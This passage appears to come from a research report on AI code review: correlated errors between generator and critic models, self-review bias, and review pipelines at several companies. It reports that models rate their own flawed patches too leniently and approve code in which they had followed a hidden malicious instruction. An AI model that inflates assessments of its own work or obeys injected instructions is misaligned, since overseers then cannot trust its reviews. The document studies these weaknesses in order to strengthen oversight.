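The generator can count as one of the readers, because it can catch mistakes while writing. Suppose it could make 100 mistakes and catches 50 of them, so only the other 50 reach the critic. If the correlation between the generator's misses and the critic's is 0.6, the critic misses 40 of those 50. Its recall on the work it reviews is then 20%, although it would have caught half of the original 100.

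| Correlation | Defects both miss | Critic's recall on defects the generator missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 32.5% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% |

A critic that shares some of the generator's blind spots can still let fewer defects through than a weaker, independent critic. If the generator misses half of all defects and the critic misses 20%, with a correlation of 0.3 between their misses, 16% of defects get past both. If the critic instead misses half of all defects, independently of the generator, 25% get past both.

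A positive correlation between two models' errors doesn't prove that they learned the same bad habits, since some defects are hard for everybody. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs that people had written independently often failed on the same inputs. To show that a critic shares the generator's particular blind spots, researchers would need to find that an equally able but unrelated critic catches more of the same defects.

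A critic may share the generator's blind spots because it works in the same conversation that produced the code, because it is the same model, or because another company trained it in a similar way.

### Reviewing in the same conversation

When a developer asks a coding agent to check code it has just written, the review takes place in the same conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) studied this arrangement with ten models. In one test, models wrote patches for real software issues and rated how likely the patches were to be correct, either in the same conversation or in a new one that presented the patch as material from the user.

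When a model rated its own patches in a new conversation, it rated a working patch above a failing one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it rated the patch in the next turn of the same conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. Ratings rose more for bad patches than for good ones. In another test, reviewing in the same conversation made a model five times more likely to approve a patch in which it had followed a malicious instruction hidden in the code.

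Just telling a model that it had written the code had little effect on the bias. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when the researchers inserted somebody else's work into the conversation as if the model had produced it, so a test that uses prepared examples can make this kind of self-review look safer than it is. Letting the models reason more didn't consistently reduce the bias.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) suggests that models often fail to correct their own errors even when they have the knowledge to do so. When errors that models could correct in text from an outside source appeared in their own output, they failed to correct nearly two thirds of them on average. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figure was 41%. Inserting a word that signals a correction reduced these failures by 89% on average.

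The effect was much smaller when models had to list errors instead of rating the work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared Claude's reviews in a new session with its reviews in the session that produced the work. The new sessions scored 28.6% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, and the original sessions scored 27.1%. That difference could easily be chance. Both sets of reviews found largely the same errors.

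### When the critic is the same model

Starting a new conversation removes a model's bias toward its earlier answer but doesn't change its training. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models as solvers and checkers of problems in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. They measured how much more often the answers a checker accepted were right, compared with all of the solver's answers. For example, if a model solves 60% of problems and 75% of its accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

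Checking helped least when models checked their own answers, slightly more when they checked answers from other models in the same family, and most when they checked answers from other families. The more similar two models' answers were, the more likely one was to accept the other's wrong answers. Stronger models were also more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in their own family.

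Part of the explanation may be that strong models already check their work. Lu and colleagues found signs of self-checking in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% from two older model families. The errors that remain are ones the same model has already missed once, like the 50 mistakes in the earlier example.

Differences in ability also complicate this comparison. Most of the models a strong checker reviews outside its own family are weaker than it is, so their errors may be easier to spot. The study included no programming tasks, and the results on code are less clear.

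#### Adding a second model

Song's main experiment tested whether reviews by two different models find more defects than two reviews by the same model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean, then planted five errors in each, for a total of 150. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two of Google's Gemini models reviewed the work in 900 sessions.

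One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%, a statistically significant difference. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the pieces for which every review succeeded, they found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Much of the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different model. In the published comparison, GPT-5.4 found 64 errors. Claude found 56 in its best round of reviews, but 37 and 29 in the other two. Song acknowledges that the published pairing is one of the more favourable. Across other combinations of rounds, the mixed pair found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and Claude alone found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

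Claude and GPT-5.4, which come from different companies, had 65 misses in common among the 150 errors. If their misses had been independent, they would have shared about 54. The correlation between their misses is about 0.3.

The experiment provides less evidence about the generator's blind spots, because Claude planted the errors deliberately rather than overlooking them while writing. The scoring may also have undercounted Claude's findings, since it relied on Korean keywords and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the best round were in English. On code alone, Claude's fresh reviews had the highest F1, at 41%, compared with 37% for GPT-5.4. On the tutorials, all the outside reviewers did better than Claude. Song didn't test whether these differences between types of work could be due to chance.

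#### Swapping the writer and the reviewer

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes that models had made naturally. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, each wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems, then reviewed both sets. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return either the original program or a corrected version.

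| Writer | Passed without review | Passed after Claude's review | Passed after Codex's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

If models were blind mainly to their own mistakes, a different model should fix more of those mistakes than the model that made them. Codex's solutions fit this pattern weakly, since Claude fixed 26 of the 33 failures and Codex fixed 21. Claude's solutions don't fit it, since each model fixed three of the ten failures.

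The results look more like a difference in ability. Claude was the stronger programmer and the more useful reviewer, while Codex mostly did harm by rewriting Claude's correct programs. Xiang and colleagues say that their design can't fully separate the effect of who reviews whom from that of the models' gap in ability. Even so, Codex fixed nearly two thirds of its own failures by rereading them, so most of those mistakes were oversights rather than defects it couldn't see.

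This experiment may understate the value of a critic, because rewriting did harm that an approver might have prevented. A critic that comments leaves the original program in place, and an approver can reject a bad suggestion. In one case, Codex replaced a working method for tracking a median with a faulty one. A developer who saw this as a proposed change could have run both versions.

#### A result that depends on the threshold

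In eight readings of the 110 defective solutions written by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 33, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, also from Anthropic, flagged only four. CrossAudit, the reviewing system that Dong studied, won't run if the user lists the same vendor for the generator and the critic, so Dong left the generator's vendor undeclared for the Sonnet test.

This looks like strong evidence against using the same vendor, but Sonnet was also less willing to block anything. It flagged five of 150 correct solutions, compared with 24 for GPT-5.6 Terra. When Dong counted every comment instead of only the serious ones, the order reversed:

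| Critic and rule | Defective solutions flagged | Correct solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, serious comments | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, serious comments | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, any comment | 34.5% | 19.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, any comment | 59.1% | 34.0% |

Under the looser rule, each critic flagged defective solutions about 1.7 or 1.8 times as often as correct ones, so neither was clearly better at telling them apart. Sonnet often raised concerns about the defective solutions but didn't rate those concerns as serious enough to block them. The concerns may not have been about the real defects, though.

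The critics' settings also differed. Sonnet ran at temperature 0, which makes a model give nearly the same answer each time, so rereading the code added little. After one reading, the gap between the critics was 10 percentage points instead of 26.

When Haiku reviewed scientific data, it flagged 67 of 140 clean tables. In at least 48 of those cases, it made a claim that the file contradicted, such as a wrong number of rows. A model that makes such errors would review data from any source poorly, so these results can't show much about whether models are more lenient toward work by related models.

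#### OpenAI's reviewer on Codex's code

Trębacz and colleagues tested OpenAI's reviewer on known bugs in the company's code, some written by people and some by Codex, which uses the same underlying model as the reviewer. The reviewer's recall was consistently higher on the human-written code, and it fell faster on Codex's code when they gave the reviewer less computation.

A shared blind spot could produce this pattern, but so could harder bugs. If Codex removes its obvious mistakes before submitting a change, the remaining ones will take longer to find, whoever reviews them. Testing a critic from another vendor could help distinguish the two explanations. If its recall also fell faster on Codex's code, the bugs would probably be harder for critics in general.

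In daily use, authors changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for human-written ones. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains "similarly effective" and that OpenAI's oversight hasn't meaningfully weakened, but they admit that they have no clean, direct measurement.

The addressed rates are fairly close, but they cover only comments that the reviewer made, so they leave out any bugs it missed. The known bugs came from an earlier OpenAI reviewer's comments, so they can't include a kind of bug that OpenAI's models always miss. OpenAI's evidence therefore can't rule out shared blind spots, although it does rule out a general collapse in the reviewer's performance.

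### Different vendors, similar mistakes

Even a critic from another company is not fully independent of the model that wrote the code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Choosing among the wrong options at random would give 33%.

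Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers slightly more often. More accurate models also made errors that were more alike, even when they came from different companies.

Two models can often agree simply because both are accurate. If two unrelated models each answer 90% of questions correctly, both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match 82% of the time by chance. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures only the agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Even with these corrections, it finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

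They then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

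Later studies suggest that using a critic from the same vendor as the model that wrote the code may not make their errors overlap much more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models judged which of two answers was better. The average correlation between errors was 0.42 for judges from different providers and 0.40 among Google's Gemini judges. Strong and weak models shared fewer errors, but a weak critic has less to contribute. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also found closely correlated errors when small models estimated quantities, with no clear difference between models from the same family and models from different families.

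Shared errors are especially damaging when models vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A team with several critics can read all their comments instead of taking a vote. One critic is then enough to reveal a defect, but the team also receives every critic's false alarms.

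Yang and colleagues tested critics on real security flaws, which gives more direct evidence about overlooked bugs than testing whether models choose tempting wrong answers. Their eight critics came from five vendors and missed between 22% and 68% of the flaws. All eight missed the same flaw in 23 of 265 cases, compared with about one in 5,000 if their misses had been independent.

The published counts for two OpenAI models in that test, GPT-5.6 sol and GPT-6 sol, give a correlation of about 0.56 between their misses. Using the older model as a second critic would have caught only four flaws that the newer one missed. Some of the 23 flaws that every critic missed may just have been hard to find, so the result doesn't show how much of the overlap comes from similar training.

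Models also write similar bugs. Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models solve 224 programming problems, then tested groups of the resulting programs that voted on each output. Groups of five programs by the same model achieved 24% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, while groups from more than one model achieved 44%. Changing the programming language helped less than mixing models, and changing the prompt, including asking for an unconventional solution, made almost no difference.

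Ability also matters. The groups from a single model completely solved 94% of problems, compared with 91% for the other groups, probably because more of the single-model groups came from the strongest models.

The overlap was larger on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, where hidden defects often occur. Part of that increase arises because Nogueira and colleagues' overlap score rises with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many tests of edge cases. When they read the faulty programs, they also found that failures that looked different often had the same cause.

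### Rules that the code doesn't contain

Several models can miss the same bug because the rule it breaks can't be inferred from the code. Zietsman (2026) tested this in three small experiments, each using five Python functions with one planted bug apiece. The critics saw the code without a specification and reviewed each function five times.

The first experiment used textbook bugs, such as an off-by-one error and a wrong rule for leap years. Claude caught all of them every time, even though it had also written the code. The second used rules from particular professions. Claude always caught a flat tax rate where the rate should have risen with income. But it missed that a function estimated interest rates in a way that bond markets don't use. In all five reviews, it called the calculation correct and complained about how the data might be sorted.

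The third experiment compared four reviewers. Claude, Codex and Gemini come from different companies, while Amazon Q ran on a Claude model.

| Function with the planted bug | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Start of the trading day for gas | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
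| Check digit in a ship's number | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Electricity bill | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

In the aircraft function, the bug swapped the reserve times for jets and piston aircraft. In every review, Claude presented the swapped values as the official ones, while Gemini corrected them. Using a different vendor helped here because its model had learned the rule. No model flagged that certain medical codes, which record the external cause of an injury, can't be the main diagnosis, so using another vendor made no difference. Amazon Q did much worse than Claude, which shows that even related models can have different gaps.

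Small clues changed the results. Amazon Q caught the gas bug in all five reviews until Zietsman removed an unused line of code that hinted at the answer.

Zietsman chose the 15 bugs in these experiments to test the idea, so the percentages don't indicate how often such bugs occur. The experiments do show that some blind spots come from missing information. A human developer who had never worked with medical codes would probably have approved that function too.

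### Reducing the overlap

Starting a new conversation is the easiest remedy. It avoids the bias that Khullar and colleagues measured, although Song's results suggest it may add few findings. Asking again in the same conversation is worse. In Song's experiment, a second review in the same session had an F1 score of 21.7%, compared with 28.6% for one review in a new session. That was the only significant difference among the nine comparisons with the new-session reviews.

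Adding another vendor's model makes sense if it is about as good as the first, but choosing a weaker critic just because it is independent is harder to justify. In Song's experiment, the lightweight Gemini model scored lower than Claude did when reviewing its own work, and adding the stronger Gemini model to Claude and GPT-5.4 only raised the share of errors found from 56.7% to 58.0%. Outside reviewers also raised false alarms, about 9% of which seemed to come from gaps in their own knowledge, most often when they claimed that a real tool or feature didn't exist.

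A written specification helps with rules that no model could work out from the code. Zietsman discovered this by accident in the first version of the second experiment, where the description above each function stated the correct rule and the critic only had to compare the code with it. Zietsman had to remove the rules to make the test meaningful. Dong's critic diagnosed some bugs only after Dong added a missing rule to the task description.

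However, the specification has to come from somebody who knows the rule. If the generator writes both the code and the specification, both could contain the same mistake about reserve fuel, and a critic would find that they match. An approver who knows aviation could spot the error more easily in a one-line rule than in the code.

The results of executed tests don't depend on a model's opinion. Zietsman's tests caught all 15 bugs, but the person who wrote them already knew where the bugs were. In ordinary work, a model that treats a prefix check as enough to protect `/safedir` is unlikely to write a test that requests `/safedir_evil/x`. Zietsman cites a 2025 study which found that tests written by models reflected the models' own typical errors, while people's errors were more varied.

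Tests also miss defects that appear only when several parts of a program have to fit together. *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that 97% of the structural failures it detected in generated code had passed type checks, tests and static analysis. These failures were most common in tasks that combined configuration, routing and data formats (45% of cases, compared with 13–16% for simpler tasks).

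Writing the tests from the specification before the generator starts should reduce the overlap, because the person or model writing them hasn't seen the generator's solution. For the `/safedir` function, the specification could exclude neighbouring directories and symbolic links from what counts as inside `/safedir`. Each rule leads directly to a test that GPT-4's version would have failed.

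## What has happened where AI review is in daily use?

AI now reviews nearly every code change at OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies say developers find most of the comments useful or correct. Both companies also sell these reviewers, and their figures cover how people respond to comments and how often teams undo changes, which is only indirect evidence of the defects the reviewers catch or miss. Independent studies mostly record who reviewed a change and rarely track what went wrong afterwards.

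### Comments that lead to a change

In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues reported that OpenAI's reviewer checked every internal pull request. Programmers changed the code after 52.7% of its comments, and over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive. Outside the company, it was reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests a day as of October 2025. The researchers also credit it with preventing several critical failures, but they don't describe any.

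An addressed rate of 52.7% is good evidence that the comments aren't mostly noise. It is little evidence of how important they are, because a renamed variable counts as much as a closed security hole. An AI reviewer might leave 50 comments about style and 50 about possible bugs. The addressed rate would be 53% whether authors acted on 45 style comments and eight bug reports or on eight style comments and 45 bug reports, but the reviewer would be far more useful in the second case.

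The rate also depends on who makes the change. OpenAI's authors often had help from Codex. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) explains that by November 2026 an agent could do the whole job. A developer types `/ship`, and Claude opens a pull request, reviews it, and fixes the reported issues it judges valid. It then watches the pull request for up to seven days and works on failed checks and new comments. On the Claude Code team, an agent may fix a reported issue before the author returns to the pull request.

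Having an agent make the fix is convenient, but an addressed comment then no longer shows that a person agreed with the critic, as it does when a developer decides to make the fix. It shows only that a model acted on a comment from another model, or from itself. An addressed rate that counts both kinds of fix can rise without the comments getting any better.

The company behind the coding agent OpenHands uses a related measure. In *The Verification Stack*, Wang and Smith (2026) describe six months in which its AI reviewer posted over 1,000 reviews on more than 900 pull requests in one repository. A model listed every suggestion from the reviewer or a person and checked whether the merged code reflected it. They call the share of the reviewer's suggestions that made it into the merged code "precision", and count a review without suggestions as perfectly precise. Their "recall" is the reviewer's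 share of all the suggestions that made it into the merged code.

Both numbers can be calculated without knowing where the bugs are. If the AI reviewer suggests one good change and the human reviewers suggest nothing, its "recall" is 100%, even if everyone missed ten bugs. The AI reviewer also usually comments first, so it gets credit for problems that a person would have raised later.

Wang and Smith report a 58% fall in the average time to merge. Test coverage rose by nearly 25%, and automated tools found fewer signs of poor code. One maintainability score got worse, which Wang and Smith attribute to the repository more than doubling in size. The AI reviewer may well have contributed to the improvements, but they had no similar project without one to compare against.

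### Comments that nobody marks as wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic said that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments had risen from 16% to 54% since it began using its AI reviewer. Most of the increase presumably comes from the reviewer commenting on changes that people would have passed without comment. The figure doesn't show whether people now comment more or less. The total could have reached 54% even if the share of pull requests with human comments had fallen from 16% to 5%.

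Anthropic also reported results by pull request size. The reviewer found issues in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5 issues. It found issues in 31% of those with fewer than 50 changed lines, with an average of 0.5. That is more than one issue per 100 lines in the small changes and less than 0.75 in the large ones. The difference could be because large changes contain long stretches of routine code or because the reviewer misses more in them, and the averages don't show which.

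Developers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This would mean a precision above 99% only if developers checked every finding and marked all the wrong ones. Rating is optional, and under the documentation for Anthropic's *Code Review*, developers should use the thumbs-down for noisy comments as well as wrong ones.

In the study of open-source projects by Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, developers replied to only 7% of the comments they left unresolved. If Anthropic's engineers marked only 7% of wrong findings as incorrect, a reviewer that was wrong 10% of the time would have 0.7% of its findings marked incorrect. The true error rate could be much lower than 10%. OpenAI's 80% has a similar weakness, because the people who react to a comment may not be typical of those who read it.

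Single cases can be more informative than these rates. Anthropic's reviewer flagged the one-line change that would have broken a service's authentication. This is the kind of defect a critic is supposed to catch, because it was easy to overlook in the diff but obvious once pointed out. It is unclear how much damage the comment prevented, since a test or a cautious release might have exposed the fault within minutes, or customers might have found it first. One success also doesn't show how often the reviewer misses similar changes.

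### How the Claude Code team approves a change

By October 2026, Anthropic had moved much further. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) describes a process in which Claude writes about 90% of the code and machines do most of the reading. The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who can be the author, without causing more incidents or reverts (changes that undo earlier ones).

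A typical change passes through these layers:

1. **Verification.** Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter, which checks for style problems and common mistakes. A second agent reviews the diff in a fresh context.
2. **Required checks.** Automated systems check the code's types, run the tests on several platforms and package the program. Any failure blocks the merge.
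3. **AI review.** Agents search for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and the system ranks the findings that survive by severity.
4. **Security review.** This is a separate pass. An open finding from either review blocks the merge.
5. **Risk-based approval.** A classifier reads the change and decides whether it needs approval from no person, one or two.
6. **Merge queue.** The checks run again with the change applied to the latest version of the main code.
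7. **Gradual release.** The change starts behind a flag, a switch that can turn it off quickly. Anthropic's employees use it first, and then it reaches the public in stages. The author and the engineer on call watch for trouble and can repair the change or roll it back.

The classifier is the biggest departure from ordinary code review. If it mistakes a risky change for a routine one, the change can reach users without anybody having read it. Code like the `/safedir` function, which is small, tidy and well tested, might look routine. The team limits this danger by requiring a person's approval for changes to certain parts of the code. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), these include billing, the automatic updater and the files that control the automated checks, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's.

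InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes some failures in the review process. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink.

The team also turns every past incident into a test case for the reviewer, and keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if the score on these cases goes up. This score is a better guide to recall than the addressed rate, because each case is a fault that got through and did some harm. But the cases can't include faults that nobody has noticed.

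The main objection in *Claude Reviewing Claude* is that the bug hunters, the voters and the security reviewer are all Claude, so they may share blind spots. Its author has models from other companies review code after Claude does. Over about five weeks, 51 of these second reviews covered a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them, the other model reported at least one bug that Claude checked and accepted as real, and in 29 the bug was serious. One bug, closely related to the `/safedir` flaw, let a user read another user's files by using encoded slashes in a file path to get outside the permitted folder. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

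paddo calls these numbers rough. Some commits landed between the two reviews, so Claude can't have missed all of the bugs, and one large pull request supplied 12 of the 29 serious results. There was also no comparison with a second review by Claude. A fresh reading by the same model would probably have found some of the bugs too, so the logs don't show how much of the gain came from using a different company's model.

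In November 2026, Anthropic began offering customers a similar arrangement. Its reviewer could not approve pull requests in March, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) describes an agent, Claude Approvals, that can. A team writes a policy file specifying which changes Claude may approve and which need a person. Anthropic advises most customers to start in a mode where the agent only observes, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026).

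Pogorelec also describes a case at Anthropic in which some documentation wrongly implied that a certain key could retrieve usage data. An agent wrote the correction, the AI reviewer found no reason to block it, a documentation reviewer signed off, and Claude Approvals passed it. The correction merged that evening. A bad decision would have done little harm, so this was a sensible place to begin but a poor test of how the agent handles a dangerous change.

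### What fewer reverts can show

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code's codebase more than doubled, while the share the team reverted fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, because a sharp drop in review quality would probably have raised that share.

It doesn't necessarily mean that fewer changes failed. Here is a calculation with invented numbers that match the reported limits:

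| | June | September |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share reverted | 5% | 3% |
| Reverted pull requests | 50 | 60 |

The share falls by 40%, but the team reverts ten more changes than before. The real figures are "more than" double and "more than" 40%, so the number of reverts could have risen or fallen. The share would also fall if agents split the same work into smaller pieces. Splitting one change into two adds a pull request to the total but doesn't add a revert if only one half is faulty.

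Engineers can deal with a failure in ways that may not show up as a revert. They can switch off the flag or "fix forward", which means merging a repair on top of the faulty change. A team that gets better at either will revert less, even if it merges just as many bugs. This is good for users, but the drop in reverts comes from the release process, not the reviewer.

Revert rates also tend to miss defects that surface late, because a team normally reverts a change when somebody notices a failure soon, while the change is still easy to remove. The PHP flaws that researchers reported in 2026 had been in the code for more than a decade, and a revert rate would have counted the changes that introduced them as successes. The Claude Code team published its figures in mid-October, so if it counted reverts by the month of the merge, its September changes had had less time to fail than its June ones.

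Even if failures did fall, there could be several causes. Over those months, the tests, the checks before release and the model that writes the code may all have improved. Anthropic acknowledges part of this alongside the figures, where it calls Claude's review "one layer of a broader process". The team did not run the process without the AI reviewer for comparison, so we can't tell from the difference between June and September how much the reviewer contributed.

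### Incidents at Meta and reverts elsewhere

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that can approve and merge changes by itself. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000 of them. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate of other changes at Meta and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents, meaning failures in live services.

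The comparison is between different kinds of changes, though. *RADAR at Meta* (2026), a commentary on the system, lists what RADAR excludes, including sensitive infrastructure, unfinished work and code subject to financial reporting rules. A statistical model then estimates how likely each remaining change is to cause an incident. Next, a language model reviews the change, and any sign of a bug, a security problem or high complexity disqualifies the change from automatic approval. Changes that pass must still clear fixed checks, such as tests, before RADAR merges them.

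Such filtering can produce a lower revert rate without any help from the AI review. Suppose engineers end up reverting 1% of routine changes and 3% of risky ones, whoever approves them. If the AI system handles only the routine changes and people review the risky ones, the system's revert rate will be one third of theirs, even if it approves everything.

The gap in incidents is too large to dismiss. It suggests that Meta can identify many changes that are unlikely to do serious damage, which is useful when reviewers are short of time. But RADAR's risk model is built to predict incidents, so a low incident rate among the changes it lets through mainly suggests that the model predicts well. To learn whether the AI review catches as much as a person would, Meta would have to send some of the same low-risk changes to human reviewers and compare the outcomes.

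*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a second company, which automated more of its review as AI wrote more of its code. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly across the company, and it did not rise for individual developers as they adopted AI. AI-written pull requests merged at the same rate as others, although they were larger, with a median of 66 changed lines compared with 41.

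People at that company also kept reading the code. AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. The stable revert rate therefore reflects both human and automated review. The study's stated limitations are that developers may have used AI for safer changes, that a growing number of pull requests dilutes the revert share, and that merge and revert rates do not capture defects, incidents or poor maintainability.

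These records make it unlikely that AI review has caused a large, obvious jump in failures at the companies that published them. They don't show how many failures it prevented. No published study appears to have compared the number of incidents caused by similar changes with and without AI review.

### Who looks at code that agents write

Outsiders can examine the reviews recorded on public GitHub projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in repositories with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. Of these pull requests, 61% had no recorded review, and only 16% had any visible human participation. Agents wrote 72% of the review comments.

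Read alone, these numbers suggest that people hardly look at what agents write. But the researchers also compared pull requests by agents and by people within the same repositories, and most of the apparent neglect disappears:

| Recorded review | Agents' pull requests, all repositories | Agents' pull requests, shared repositories | People's pull requests, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 29% | 35% |
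| By agents only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| By agents and people | 12% | 24% | 14% |
| By people only | 4% | 6% | 17% |
| Any human participation | 16% | 30% | 31% |

In the shared repositories, people visibly took part in reviewing about three in ten pull requests, whether an agent or a person wrote the code. Duma and colleagues did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, but the overall 61% seems to be due in large part to projects where recorded review of agents' work is rare.

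About a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written pull requests. An instruction may come from careful reading, or it may just pass along an error message. The category for ordinary human review also includes one-word approvals and thanks, so it isn't a pure measure of scrutiny either.

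The study also counts a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even though a maintainer may have read every line and approved it without commenting. A reviewer who does comment might still miss a hidden defect.

Human review of agent-written pull requests may have become more common over time. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of merged agent-written pull requests on GitHub had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. Duma and colleagues used data from 2025 and didn't limit it to merged work, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

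Agarwal and colleagues have little confidence in the trend. In 40% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. That developer can reasonably be counted either as an independent reviewer, in which case agents' code gets more independent review than people's code, or as an author checking their own work, in which case it gets less.

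Most of the evidence from companies is self-reported. In the LeadDev survey that Kerner describes, sponsored by the review vendor CodeRabbit, 47% of the 377 respondents said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote, but 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% said yes to both. For many teams, then, the agents' self-review supplements human review rather than replacing it.

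The human review may be shallow. When asked how well they understand the code, 58% of respondents said they grasp the intent but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Hidden defects can get through this kind of review. Although 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI tool flags, that step can only remove false alarms. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far the effects of a change might spread.

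A survey like this records what people believe about their organizations, and a company that sells AI review has an interest in results that make review look like a bottleneck. Still, only 22% of respondents said their organizations track escaped defects, the ones that reach production, which helps explain why the evidence from daily use is so thin. 30% said their organizations track their AI tools' token use, and 24% said theirs track no review metrics.

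## Does approval assisted by critiques train better models?

OpenAI built its first critics both to improve what models learn and to catch flaws in finished work. If raters who see critiques give better ratings, a generator trained on those ratings should make fewer hidden mistakes. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests this with human raters. Several teams have used critics without raters to improve generators, but they measured success with tests or known answers, which reveal little about hidden defects.

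### From a comment to a changed model

For the `/safedir` function, the intended process would go like this:

1. The critic comments that `startswith()` accepts a neighbouring directory such as `/safedir_evil`.
2. The rater confirms the flaw and ranks GPT-4's function below a clumsier one that resolves the path properly.
3. The reward model learns from many such rankings to give prefix checks a low score.
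4. Training moves the generator towards answers with higher scores, so it writes fewer prefix checks, even for users whose code no critic will ever read.

The first step has the most evidence, since raters who see critiques report more real flaws. There is less evidence for the second. In an experiment by Saunders and colleagues, raters gave a model's summaries lower ratings when they saw critiques. But RLHF trains models on which answer raters prefer, so lower ratings help only if the flawed answer's rating drops more than the good one's. When OpenAI's researchers asked raters to choose the better of two answers, model-written critiques made no reliable difference.

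The last two steps are untested for ratings made with a critic's help. McAleese and colleagues write that an ideal evaluation would compare code from two generators, one trained on ratings made with critiques and the other on ratings made without them. They considered this too expensive, so they assumed that helping raters catch more bugs would produce a better generator. In their audit of "flawless" answers, they found ratings that needed correcting, but they don't report training a model on the corrected ratings.

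No experiment seems to have tested yet whether models improve when they are trained on ratings people give after reading a model's critiques. *EnGRICH* (2026) is the closest recent work with human feedback. It trains a reward model on 60,000 pairs of answers, 12,000 of them accompanied by critiques derived from human feedback, but those critiques come from people rather than a model.

### Mistakes that raters share

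McAleese and colleagues give one reason their assumption might be wrong. Critics can remove some human biases from the ratings but may introduce others, and consistent new biases could make RLHF work worse.

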